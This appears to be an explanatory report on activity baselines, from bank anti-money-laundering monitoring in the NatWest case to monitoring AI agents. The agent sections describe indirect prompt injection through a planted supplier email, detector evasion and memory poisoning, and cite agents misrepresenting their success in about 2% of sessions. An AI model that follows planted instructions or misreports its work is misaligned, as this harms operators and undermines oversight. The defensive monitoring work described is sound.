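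NatWest did not review or tune its Security Blanket rule between 2008 and 2016, because the work was complex and needed a separate test environment. The rule's data may have kept updating, but nobody checked whether its settings still worked. The rule raised four alerts on Fowler Oldfield between August and November 2015, nearly two years after the large deposits began.

A bank can catch a misread feed by comparing totals from two independent sources. If the cash centres counted £10 million yesterday and the monitoring software recorded £4 million of cash, the bank should account for the other £6 million before trusting any baseline. In the United States, the FFIEC expects periodic reviews to confirm that monitoring filters accurately capture the intended information. The comparison takes little work, but someone must have the authority and time to fix any errors.

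### An update that made the records worse

In 2013 NatWest's parent group tried to bring its customer data up to date. One programme gave customers more detailed trade codes, and another recalculated their risk ratings from information in the group's systems. Fowler Oldfield's trade was wrongly changed from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores". On 7 December 2013 its risk rating fell from high to low.

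The bank never established exactly how this happened. Cockerill thought the new code may have contributed, along with low-risk factors such as the company's location. That same month, Fowler Oldfield deposited nearly £400,000 in cash. The relationship manager raised the rating to medium in April 2014, but it did not return to high until March 2016.

The rating made little difference to the software, which had no specific rules for high-risk customers until March 2016. Staff had to review high-risk customers at least once a year, but NatWest carried out no periodic reviews of Fowler Oldfield in nearly five years, even while its rating was high.

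Before a bank accepts a mass update, it should look at the customers who would get less scrutiny afterwards. At NatWest, a sample of those moving from high to low risk might have included a gold dealer with rapidly growing cash deposits. The bank later introduced a monthly report to make sure it reviews every customer whose high risk rating is lowered.

### Twenty-one warnings

Between November 2013 and June 2016, NatWest staff made 11 internal reports about Fowler Oldfield, and the software raised 10 alerts. Staff noticed things that no baseline covered, such as large numbers of Scottish notes in English branches and a musty smell that suggested long storage. Despite these warnings, NatWest did not report Fowler Oldfield to the authorities until the police told the bank about their investigation. According to O'Donoghue, the police had begun investigating after a security company raised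 concerns about a sharp rise in cash collections.

The investigators did not have the forms describing the expected business, or the customer's risk rating, and did not ask for them. They also lacked access to the relationship manager's database, where the manager had written in June 2014 that the change in the business had "significant money laundering implications". They requested access in April 2015, but no document confirms that they got it.

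Investigators relied heavily on the relationship manager's explanations instead of comparing the account with its baseline, and nobody checked some of the facts behind those explanations. For example, NatWest believed that a Manchester law firm was checking Fowler Oldfield's customers, but the firm had "no record" of any such instruction, according to the agreed facts quoted in Legal Futures' *Fraudsters lied about retaining Manchester solicitors to fool NatWest*. The investigators' office was also new, had high staff turnover and put more emphasis on closing alerts within 30 days than on investigating them well.

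The investigators also failed to consider earlier warnings when they decided on each new one. Cockerill added that closing the alerts would have made later ones less likely, because "the algorithm learned from experience". The judge did not explain how it learned. The software may have counted the deposits as normal activity, or it may have learned directly from the investigators' decisions. Either way, the deposits distorted the baseline that should have exposed them.

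The fine was £264.8 million. The judge, Cockerill, started from the £287.8 million that Fowler Oldfield deposited during the period of the offences, and took off 40% because the bank had failed to monitor laundering but had not committed it. She then doubled the result for culpability, added 15% for punishment and deterrence, and deducted a third for the guilty plea. NatWest's fees from the customer, adjusted for inflation, were about £460,000.

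### Eight months of cash deposits

Criminal deposits can quickly become part of a customer's baseline. Suppose the software raises an alert when a month's cash deposits are more than three times the average of the previous three months. This is not NatWest's own rule. Fowler Oldfield deposited £170,000 in the 22 months before the change, which gives a starting average of about £7,700 a month.

| Month | Cash deposited | Average of previous three months | Ratio | Alert |
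|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | £148,760 | £7,700 | 19.3 | Yes |
| December 2013 | £395,500 | £55,000 | 7.2 | Yes |
| January 2014 | £700,868 | £184,000 | 3.8 | Yes |
| February 2014 | £1,219,264 | £415,000 | 2.9 | No |
| March 2014 | £936,969 | £772,000 | 1.2 | No |
| April 2014 | £1,872,644 | £952,000 | 2.0 | No |
| May 2014 | £2,168,068 | £1,343,000 | 1.6 | No |
| June 2014 | £2,353,156 | £1,659,000 | 1.4 | No |

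The rule raises three alerts and then no more, although deposits more than triple between January and June. More than £8.5 million of the £9.8 million deposited in these eight months arrives after the last alert. A test against the declared baseline of no cash raises an alert every month.

### Kinds of drift

Researchers often classify drift by its speed. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring changes. Sudden changes are the easiest to detect, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026). The November deposits, which were 19 times the earlier average, fit that pattern. But a bank also needs to know what caused a change, because the cause determines what it should do with the baseline.

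| Cause | Example | What to do with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's lawful change | A café opens a second site | Update it once there is evidence of the new site |
| Growing crime | A shop adds more criminal cash each month | Keep the old one and investigate |
| A shift across all customers | A lockdown closes every café | Adjust it for the whole peer group |
| A changed or faulty data feed | The software records cash as cheques | Correct the data and recalculate |
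| A new way to pay | Customers can now send much larger instant payments | Start a new one, using peers at first |

Lawful changes in customers' account activity are common. *Learning Transactions Representations for Information Management in Banks* (2024) gives the examples of taking out a loan or starting a new job. Fowler Oldfield gave a similar explanation, saying that its business model had changed. Its payment records could show that the account's activity had changed in November 2013, but not whether the explanation was true.

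Criminals can avoid the three-month rule by increasing their deposits gradually. If cash deposits grow by 80% every month, each month's total is at most 2.9 times the average of the previous three. Deposits starting at £7,700 a month would reach £8.9 million a month after a year without raising an alert.

A change that affects everyone can produce thousands of alerts at once. Suppose a lockdown cuts the average café's cash deposits from $18,000 a month to $2,000 for half a year. When the cafés reopen and deposits return to normal, they are nine times the average of the previous three months, so the rule flags every café. Dividing each café's increase by the typical increase among its peers would remove these alerts. This comparison helps less when a type of payment is new to every account, as furlough money was at Nationwide during the pandemic.

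Crime can also change across a whole payment system. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) used Bitcoin transactions that the analytics company Elliptic had labelled licit or illicit. Maganti trained models on 34 periods of about two weeks each and tested them on the next 15. Early in 2019, the illicit share of labelled transactions fell from 11.1% to 1.8% from one period to the next, and every model's performance collapsed. Maganti links the fall in the illicit share to stricter checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, police action against illegal online markets and falling prices.

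One model's best threshold fell from 0.72 before the collapse to 0.40 after it, so no fixed threshold could have suited both periods. Maganti attributes the collapse mainly to the smaller share of illicit transactions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share was back at 11.8% in the last period and this model still found only 4% of the illicit transactions. The criminals' methods had probably changed as well.

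A change in a data feed often leaves a pattern that no customer would cause. If a software update makes a bank's system record cash as cheques, recorded cash deposits fall and recorded cheque deposits rise by the same amount on the same day, across thousands of accounts. NatWest's error was already present when the offences began, so there was no sudden change to detect during that period. Only a comparison with another source, such as the cash centres' counts, would have exposed it.

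New ways to pay need their own tests. NatWest let business customers and third parties deposit cash at branches without dealing with staff. The service was known to be vulnerable to laundering, but the bank had no automated rules specifically for these deposits. Raising a payment cap has a similar effect to adding a new way to pay. Before FedNow raised its cap to $10 million, no customer could have made a $5 million payment through it, so a customer's first payment of that size is always unusual.

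### Looking for drift before the outcomes are known

*Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) notes that laundering patterns change as new policies make other methods more profitable, and that fixed thresholds are hard to update in real time. Nahimana and Gaba treat this change as continuous. They warn that static thresholds become less effective without anyone noticing, and want banks to recalibrate their models on a schedule that supervisors can audit.

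*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) says that suspicious activity reports may take years to resolve, so a bank has to check its data for drift before it knows which alerts were right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to compare current data with data from a reference period and give a warning when the difference passes a threshold. For example, the bank could compare this quarter's cash deposits by cafés with last year's.

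With millions of payments, such a test can detect differences that are too small to matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly statistically significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. Each needless warning takes up staff time, so the bank should also set a minimum size for a change that deserves attention.

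These tests can also miss the change that matters most, which is when launderers start making payments that look like everyone else's. Ordinary-looking payments are then more likely to be laundering, but the overall data have not changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that a bank relying on one detection method will have unknown blind spots. Random reviews of activity below the threshold would cover some of them, but would take investigators' time.

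The number of alerts can also show that a baseline is out of date, and it is easy to track. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested malware detectors, which face a similar problem because attackers keep changing their programs. The researchers trained a model on three months of data and set a threshold that should have flagged 0.1% of harmless files. In two later months, it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%, even though a general measure of how well the model separated malware from harmless files hardly changed. For a bank with a million innocent customers, a rise from 0.1% to 0.62% would mean 6,200 false alerts instead of 1,000.

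Retraining the malware model every month kept the rate between 0.03% and 0.19%, except for one month at 0.34%. Retraining helped less in a test on card payments. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained an isolation forest on the earliest 60% of a fraud dataset and tested it on four later periods. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of fraud found, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Models trained on the later periods scored 6% to 10% higher but also declined. Drift in behaviour may not explain the whole decline, because fraud was less common after the first of the four periods and a high score is harder to reach when fraud is rarer.

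Retraining can also make explanations out of date. Ozechi found that explanations from the old model described the retrained models' decisions less accurately than new explanations did. If the bank changes the model while an investigator is still working on an alert, it should keep the original explanation as a record of why the alert arose and generate a new one for any new decision.

### Keeping the declared baseline as a fixed reference

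A moving average adjusts to a customer's activity, whether or not that activity is honest. The bank can limit this by also keeping a reference that the software can't change. For Fowler Oldfield, that reference would have been the company's declared figures of no cash and £15 million in annual sales.

The drawback of declared figures is that they go out of date. Suppose 500 of a bank's 10,000 business customers outgrow their declared figures at the start of a year. If nobody updates the figures, a monthly test raises 12 alerts on each of these customers, or 6,000 in the year. If staff review each customer after the first alert and approve a new figure where the evidence supports it, there are 500 alerts and 500 reviews.

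The bank should therefore treat the fixed reference as a series of dated versions, each with its evidence and the name of the person who approved it. At NatWest, the first version would have stopped matching the company's activity in December 2011, when the company began to arrange cash withdrawals from the bank. A second version could have allowed withdrawals but still no deposits. The deposits of November 2013 would then have conflicted with a recent, approved description of the business, and an investigator would have had good reason to doubt the company when it changed that description a second time.

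A moving reference is often better for predicting lawful behaviour. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of loan data, measured drift against roughly the last three years instead of the whole history, and borrowers from ten years ago may reveal little about today's. But if a customer has been laundering money for three years, the laundering would run through the whole reference period, so a bank needs both moving and fixed references.

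### Comparing short and long windows

A bank can spot gradual growth more easily by comparing the average of the last three months with the average of the 12 months before them. In June 2014, Fowler Oldfield's deposits were only 1.4 times the average of the previous three months, but their average for April to June was 7.4 times the average for the preceding 12 months.

With a threshold of three, this test reduces the steady growth a launderer can sustain without being flagged from just over 80% a month to about 18%, which still allows a sevenfold increase in a year. The test also eventually stops flagging an increase if deposits stay at the higher level. If Fowler Oldfield's deposits had levelled off at June's amount, the ratio would have fallen below three in September.

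Comparing short and long windows produces more alerts on honest customers than the three-month rule does. If a trader moves from a market stall to a large shop and monthly cash rises tenfold, the three-month rule raises one alert. The comparison raises one in each of the first six months, unless the bank accepts the trader's explanation and resets the baseline.

### Keeping unexplained activity out of the history

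If a month raised an alert, the bank could instead leave it out of the average until someone has reviewed it. Fowler Oldfield's average would then have stayed at £7,700, and the three-month rule would have raised an alert in all eight months. June's deposits would have been about 306 times the average.

Researchers in other fields have used the same idea. *RASID* (2011) describes a system that detects people moving through a building by how they disturb Wi-Fi signals. The system updates its profile of an empty building only with groups of readings that have low anomaly scores. Otherwise, someone who stayed in the building could gradually become part of the profile.

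Excluding flagged activity from the baseline until it was reviewed would probably have failed at NatWest, because investigators did review the alerts and accepted the explanations. A bank needs to decide separately whether to close an alert and whether to add the activity to the baseline. An investigator may close an alert because there is too little evidence for a report, but that doesn't establish that the activity is normal. Only activity with a verified explanation should enter the baseline.

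Exclusion burdens some honest customers. A toy shop may trigger an alert every December, and if nobody verifies the reason, its baseline will never include Christmas sales. Growth that stays below the threshold, such as 80% a month under the three-month rule, still enters the baseline because those months raise no alerts.

The rate at which a baseline discounts old data also matters. *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) proposes a moving window in which the weight of each transaction falls exponentially with age, which helps the baseline keep up with a cardholder's changing habits. *RASID* also gives recent data more weight, but it reports that exponential weights worked poorly and instead uses weights that fall in equal steps.

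Either method can help a launderer. If the three-month rule weights the months 1, 2 and 3 from oldest to latest, January's ratio falls from 3.8 to 2.8, and the rule stops generating alerts a month earlier.

### Testing for a change point

A change-point test dates a breakpoint, or shift to a new level. Suppose a café's cash deposits over eight months, in thousands of dollars, are 18, 17, 19, 18, 27, 26, 28 and 27. The software tries every possible dividing line between two months. For each one, it calculates the average on both sides, squares each month's distance from the average on its side, and adds up the squares. The best dividing line gives the smallest total:

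- with no dividing line, the total is 166;
- with a line after the third month, it is about 69;
- with a line after the fourth month, it is 4.

The software flags a change in the café's deposits after the fourth month. An investigator can then ask the owner what happened and compare the answer with dated evidence, such as a lease or a building permit. If the evidence supports the explanation, the bank starts a new baseline from that date and avoids months of false alerts. Otherwise, the bank keeps the old baseline.

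The test takes time, because one high month could be either a new level or a single good month. The bank also has to decide how far the total must fall before a change counts. If it accepts small falls, the software will find change points in ordinary variation, and staff will have to ask customers about events that never happened. The method is less suitable for steady growth, which has no single date of change.

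### Reviews triggered by events

Staff can learn of a change before there is enough payment history to measure it. NatWest's policy required a review after certain events, including changes in a customer's ownership, structure or behaviour. The bank missed most of these events at Fowler Oldfield.

| Event | What NatWest did |
|---|---|
| New directors in December 2011 and July 2012 | No review |
| Two more directors by November 2013 | Review, but the analyst did not compare the description of the business with the payments |
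| Large cash deposits from November 2013 | No review because of the deposits |
| Relationship manager's note about laundering risk, June 2014 | No review |
| Request for information from the National Crime Agency, July 2014 | No review, and nobody recorded the request on the customer's file |
| Review in March 2016 | Described the high level of cash as "common to the sector" |

The November 2013 review shows why triggering a review is not enough. The file described the business as operating only in the United Kingdom, but the account had a significant number of international payments. An analyst who compared the file with a bank statement would have seen the difference, whatever the reason for the review.

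Reviews are expensive, and a bank that can't keep up with them gets little protection from adding more triggers. In 2011 the accountancy firm KPMG identified gaps in the division's reviews. A later assessment found "negligible" progress and a growing backlog. The group authorised £700 million for its anti-laundering systems and controls between 2010 and 2015, but had not finished its improvement programme when the relationship with Fowler Oldfield ended. NatWest Group's *nwb plc fined for breaches of regulations* (2021) acknowledged weaknesses in automated systems and failures to follow procedures.

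A bank with limited staff could first review events that conflict with the customer's baseline. Reviewing a new director at a company whose payments match its file is less urgent than reviewing a company that said it would deposit no cash and has just deposited £148,760. Repeated warnings also deserve priority, even if investigators found an explanation for each one. NatWest now requires staff to escalate an account for review after repeated decisions not to report it, and trains them to decide each case without relying on the last decision.

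## Building an activity baseline for an AI agent

A company that lets an AI agent spend its money faces much the same problem as a bank with a new customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The same model may keep the books for one company and answer customers' emails for another, so a single baseline for the model would be too loose to detect much. A better counterpart to the bank customer is a deployment, which is one AI agent in use, defined by its model version, instructions, tools, permissions and operator (the company or person that runs it). If any of these changes, the old baseline may no longer fit.

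### Profiles in computer security

Computer security has used activity baselines for decades. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model for detecting intruders. The system keeps a statistical profile of each user's past activity, matches every new log entry with the right profile, updates the profile and reports anything unusual. This can reveal a thief who logs in with a stolen password, because the thief will probably behave differently from the real user. A separate set of rules looks for known kinds of misuse.

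SRI, a research institute in California, built a system called NIDES along these lines. It kept profiles of users, groups, remote computers and the system as a whole. NIDES kept learning from new activity, so if an intruder changed an account's habits slowly, the new habits could have become part of the account's profile, as Fowler Oldfield's cash did at NatWest.

Security teams now profile both employees and machine accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* lists different warning signs for each. For an employee, they include a new device, a new dataset or work at an hour when that person almost never works. For a machine account, they include a connection to a new program, data sent to a new destination or an abnormal number of calls.

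According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), non-human accounts, including those of agents, outnumber people many times over and get less supervision. Someone may create an account for a project, give it access to a customer database and forget about it. A baseline offers little protection here, because the account looks normal until someone misuses it. The operator should first remove permissions the account doesn't need.

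### A profile for a purchasing agent

Suppose a company with 12 cafés deploys an agent to reorder supplies. The company can write a fuller declared baseline than a bank can get from a customer, because it wrote the agent's instructions and chose its tools. It then runs the agent through 30 simulated days, using last year's stock records and a copy of the ordering system, so that no money moves.

As *ProvAgent* (2026) describes, a system that learns normal behaviour needs a period without attacks to learn from. Test runs in a closed environment can also provide one. The figures in this profile are invented.

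| Item | What the company declares | What the test days show | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reorder food, drink and packaging when stock is low | Every order matches a low-stock record | Flag an order for anything else |
| Tools | Read stock records, search catalogues, place orders, email suppliers | The agent uses all four | Block any other tool |
| Counterparties | 14 approved suppliers | Orders go to 12 of them | Hold an order to anyone else |
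| Spending | About $5,000 a day | Mean $4,900, standard deviation $600 | Flag a day above $6,700 |
| Data access | Stock and price records only | Mean 900 records a day, standard deviation 100 | Block other data, flag a day above 1,200 |
| Action rate | No figure | Mean 300 tool calls a day, standard deviation 40 | Flag a day above 420 |
| Hours | 5 a.m. to 8 p.m. | Most orders before 8 a.m. | Flag an order outside the declared hours |

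Each limit on daily activity is three standard deviations above the mean, as in the bank examples. The company sets the limits on tools, suppliers and data, so the agent can't loosen them by changing its behaviour.

Thirty days is a short history, and last year's records may not include a supplier that goes bankrupt or a café that floods. The company should therefore have someone review every order for the first few weeks of real use. It could also ask the agent's vendor how similar deployments behave. The best peers are agents that do the same job with the same tools for businesses of similar size, so a coding agent would be a poor peer even if it ran on the same model.

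### One flagged day

One Tuesday the agent reads an email, apparently from its packaging supplier, with a request to send future orders to a new company. Cups are running low, so the agent orders $1,400 worth from that company.

| Test | Tuesday's activity | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Cups are low | Low stock only | No alert |
| Spending | $5,600 | $6,700 | No alert |
| Records read | 940 | 1,200 | No alert |
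| Tool calls | 318 | 420 | No alert |
| Time of order | 10:40 a.m. | 8 p.m. | No alert |
| Supplier | Not on the list | 14 approved suppliers | Order held |

An employee opens the log, finds the email just before the order, and phones the packaging supplier on the number in the company's own records. If the supplier confirms the new name, the employee releases the order and adds the name to the list, with the date and the evidence. If the supplier knows nothing about it, the employee cancels the order, checks what else the agent did after reading the email, and excludes that day from the baseline. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. An outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them.

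This investigation is much easier than the bank's enquiry into the hair salon's transfer, because the log can contain every tool call with its inputs and results, whereas a bank sees only a customer's payments. Software outside the agent should record the log, because an agent's own summary of its day, like a customer's explanation of a payment, may be inaccurate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them.

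### What an alert should do

Banks usually review a payment after it has gone through, but an agent reviewed this way may finish a harmful task before anyone opens the alert. Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds before it stops. The company running the agent therefore has to decide in advance whether each test will only notify someone, hold a single action or stop the agent.

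Holding the order to an unknown supplier would at worst delay a delivery of cups. Stopping the agent every time it spends more than usual could leave 12 cafés without milk, so a notification is enough for the spending test unless the sum is very large.

Some alerts will have nothing to do with an attack. *TrajAD* (2026) describes agents that invent invalid inputs for their tools, repeat useless steps or get stuck in loops. When its system detects such an anomaly, it halts the agent before the next step. Halting makes sense for an agent that has run the same catalogue search 200 times, since it is achieving nothing.

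A check before every step also has to be fast. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports 32 milliseconds for its small specialised model, compared with 556 to 734 milliseconds for a large language model acting as judge. The slower check would still be practical for the purchasing agent, since it would add only about three minutes a day across 300 calls. By contrast, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each session after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

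### Habits compared with the written task

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested such monitoring by comparing a baseline of past behaviour with a check against the task itself. Shavit, who works at the security company Silverfort, joined recorded runs of an office assistant into long sessions for 12 simulated users, each with a different mix of email, calendar and file tasks.

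One detector learned each user's habits from earlier sessions, including which tools the agent used, how varied their inputs were and how the calls were spaced. Shavit set it to flag 5% of ordinary calls. At that setting, it caught 24% of calls made after another person had taken over, 13% of those made as behaviour drifted gradually, and 7% of those caused by planted instructions. For the purchasing agent, a 5% rate would produce about 15 false alerts a day.

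The other check used the user's request instead of habits. Before the agent started, a language model read the request and listed the tools and inputs the task should need, and simple software flagged everything else. At the same 5% rate, this caught 76% of the calls caused by planted instructions. It was no better than chance at detecting a takeover, because the list was then based on the new person's requests and the agent did what they asked.

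In this test, a written purpose was a better defence against planted instructions than a record of habits. Shavit suggests that a standing role, unlike a single request, might also expose a takeover, but did not test this. The purchasing agent's profile has such a role, so if an intruder asked the agent to buy laptops, the order would fail the purpose test regardless of the wording.

Strict checks also interrupt harmless tasks. In a separate test on recorded tasks, Shavit's full system cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3% but flagged 40% of harmless tasks. A looser version, which let the agent look up the user's own information freely and dropped the rules about the order of steps, blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and flagged about a quarter, while 4.3% of attacks reached a harmful step. The recordings came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When Shavit tried the same kind of attack on the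 newer GPT-5.2, the model followed the planted instructions in none of 20 runs, so current agents may gain less from these checks.

### Learning the order of steps and reading the inputs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) built profiles from logs of which tools an agent called, in what order, and with what inputs and results. One test agent, which handled purchase requests for a car manufacturer, found the right category for an item, checked the budget and the buying procedure, and then submitted the request. The software broke past runs into short recurring sequences, and a language model summarised the conditions under which each one occurred. The software raised an alert if a new run's steps came in an unfamiliar order or its conditions didn't match those summaries.

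With the best of five language models, the system caught 93% of abnormal runs of the purchasing agent. The published precision implies that it also flagged about 6% of normal runs. With the weakest model, it caught 71% of abnormal runs and flagged about 22% of normal ones. The researchers had generated all of these runs. They also staged attacks on a working system at a technology company. The method caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences there, but they gave no false positive rate for that test.

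New runs can add relationships between tools to the method's profile but can't remove old ones, which is a weakness in a long-lived baseline. If one compromised run gets into the training data, the order of steps it used may remain acceptable permanently.

The central finding of *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) is that a monitor has to read what the agent sends and receives. Software that used little more than the names of the tools and the length of the responses reached an AUC of 64%, where guessing would score 50%. Software that also read the text reached 92%. On the flagged Tuesday, for example, the agent used its normal tools at a normal rate, and only the supplier's name was wrong.

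Zavrak's best method learned from labelled attacks, so it was not purely a baseline. It caught 93% of attacked sessions and flagged 7% of normal ones. On a second benchmark, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, it caught 64% and flagged 27%. Another of Zavrak's models caught only 37% of attacks that changed only a tool's input, such as a file path. A list of 14 approved suppliers would catch every switch to an unlisted supplier, so the operator should use exact lists wherever it can.

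| Study and method | Test | Detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, user's habits | Simulated sessions | 24% of takeover calls, 7% of calls from planted instructions | 5% of calls |
| Shavit, written task | Simulated sessions | 76% of calls from planted instructions | 5% of calls |
| Liu and colleagues, purchasing agent | Simulated runs | 93% of abnormal runs | About 6% of runs |
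| Liu and colleagues, company system | Staged attacks on a working system | 94% of abnormal sequences | Not given |
| Zavrak, content of tool calls | Recorded benchmark sessions | 93% of attacked sessions | 7% of sessions |

None of these tests measured real attacks on agents in everyday use. About half the runs in Liu and colleagues' main test were abnormal, which would be very unusual in a real company. If only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, 10,000 runs would produce about nine true alerts and 600 false ones.

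Some reported false positive rates are also too low because researchers measured them on the wrong sessions. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for false information planted in an agent's memory. Its first false positive rate came from sessions that contained planted material but no data theft. On 4,160 ordinary sessions with 13 models, the rate was 41%. The detector had flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending something, which uncompromised agents routinely do. Zavrak cites another study with a rate of 66.7% on harmless data. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on its own agent's ordinary work before letting a test stop any activity.

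### How agents behave in real use

Measurements of agents in real use show what a baseline has to allow for, though most of them don't test detectors. In Anthropic's data, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, at least 60 times the median. With a tail this long, a limit of three standard deviations would flag many ordinary turns.

The longest turns also nearly doubled in length in about three months, although the median hardly changed. The increase was smooth across model releases, so it probably came partly from people giving the agent harder work and more freedom. Experienced users let Claude Code act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. An agent's baseline can therefore drift because its users have changed.

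A coding agent's tasks vary more than a café's takings. It may fix one line in the morning and rewrite a whole program in the afternoon, and both are normal. The operator can set separate limits for each type of task, or check each task against its own instructions as Shavit did. The purchasing agent is easier to profile because it does the same job every day.

Agents produce an activity history quickly. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic report, so a few weeks can produce more activity than a small business's account does in a year.

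Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. A rule that held only irreversible actions would interrupt agents about once in 125 calls on average. Claude made these classifications and could not see every safeguard. Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests from the same agent into sessions. The company that makes the model may therefore be unable to build a baseline for each deployment, in which case the operator has to build it.

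### Resetting the baseline after an update

A café's activity rarely changes completely overnight, but an agent's can if its operator edits the instructions or moves to a new model. Suppose the purchasing agent moves to a new version of its model, checks every price twice and makes 520 tool calls a day. Its activity would exceed the limit of 420 and be flagged every day, even though its orders are the same.

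The purpose, suppliers, permitted data and hours in the profile still apply to the new version, because they describe the job. The company needs new averages for calls and records, since the old ones reflect how the previous version did that job. It can get them by running the new version through the same 30 simulated days before the agent places a real order. A bank can't do this when a café changes managers, because it can't rerun the café's past year under the new one.

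*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing versions:

behavioural drift = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests tested

The outcome is the type of decision, such as answering, refusing, asking a person or taking an action. If the company saves 200 test requests and the new version reaches a different outcome on 12, the drift is 6%. In ten of those, the new version might ask for approval where the old one placed an order, which is only slower. In the other two, it might place an order where the old one asked for approval, and someone should review those before the update goes live. Drift doesn't count changes within one type of outcome, such as the old version ordering five boxes of cups and the new one ordering 50, so the company should also compare suppliers and amounts.

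The saved requests should cover every kind of work the agent does. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several Claude models by hand on small programming tasks. Database and login functions stayed stable across versions, but tasks with structured data changed more. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change as a possible cause, but it could also be chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer.

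Operators may not hear about every change to a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 online model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each gave to possible next words or parts of words. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers flagged a service only when the latest shift was far larger than usual for that service. They found 37 suspected changes, almost all in models whose weights anyone can download, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked.

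The providers the researchers contacted either did not reply or would not give details, so nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities. The method in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does not need them. It sends a fixed set of ordinary questions and adds up the evidence of change over time, somewhat as CUSUM does. Neither method shows whether a change is harmful, but a warning from either is a good reason to rerun the saved tests.

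An agent might also drift without an update. In *Agent Drift* (2026), a simulation of 847 workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. That figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, so an operator shouldn't use it to schedule reviews and would do better to run the saved tests on its own agent after a long period of work.

As with a bank customer's profile, the person who edits an agent's instructions shouldn't also be able to approve its new baseline. Otherwise, a dishonest employee could add a supplier and present the change as a legitimate update.

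### When peers go wrong together

Deployments that share a model can all make the same mistake at the same time, which two separate cafés seldom do. On three occasions in 2025, users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X received a version with altered instructions. According to Chauvin and colleagues, its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Each change was made centrally, so comparing one user's chatbot with another's would have shown little.

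Suppose a vendor runs purchasing agents for 60 café chains on one model. After an update, the agents all mistake packs of ten for single items and order ten times too much. The median order also rises tenfold, so every agent's peer score stays close to what it was. Dividing each agent's increase by the typical increase among its peers prevents false alarms about cafés after a lockdown, but here it would hide the fault.

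To detect whether a model update has changed how a group of agents behaves, the vendor can compare the group's activity with its own figures from before the update, or with that of agents doing the same job on a different model. If orders from a group of 60 agents jump on the day of the update and the comparison group's don't, the model is the likely cause, and the vendor should return all 60 to the previous version instead of investigating them one at a time. The comparison group is only partly independent, because agents on different models may read the same false email or use the same faulty catalogue. A company with a single agent has no comparison group, so it should keep the test results from the last version it trusted.

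## Choosing between baselines and universal caps for AI agents

A historical baseline takes time to build, and a comparison with peers can miss a fault that affects every agent at once. A cap needs neither history nor peers. Operators can choose from several kinds:

- a spending limit restricts how much money an agent may use, in one purchase or over a period;
- a rate limit restricts how many actions it may take in a minute or an hour;
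- a step or time budget ends a task after a set number of actions or minutes, which stops an agent that is stuck in a loop;
- a payment mandate is a digitally signed permission that states what an agent may buy and on what terms.

A universal cap applies the same limit to each agent, such as $200 a day. With payment mandates, the user sets the amounts instead.

### What payment mandates limit

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for payments by agents, including payments made when the user is away. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a person who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The agent repeats the request back, and the user confirms it, for example with a fingerprint, and signs a mandate. When the agent finds tickets, it sends the mandate with the purchase, and the companies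 handling the payment check that the two match.

According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user can limit the size of a payment, the total budget, the payees, the dates, and how often and how many times the agent may pay. A mandate for monthly payments with a maximum of 12 works as a rate limit of one payment a month. The budget covers only payments under the same mandate, so a user who signs ten mandates for $1,000 each has authorised $10,000.

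AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not a language model, to make these checks, so an agent can't use persuasion to get past them. It also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

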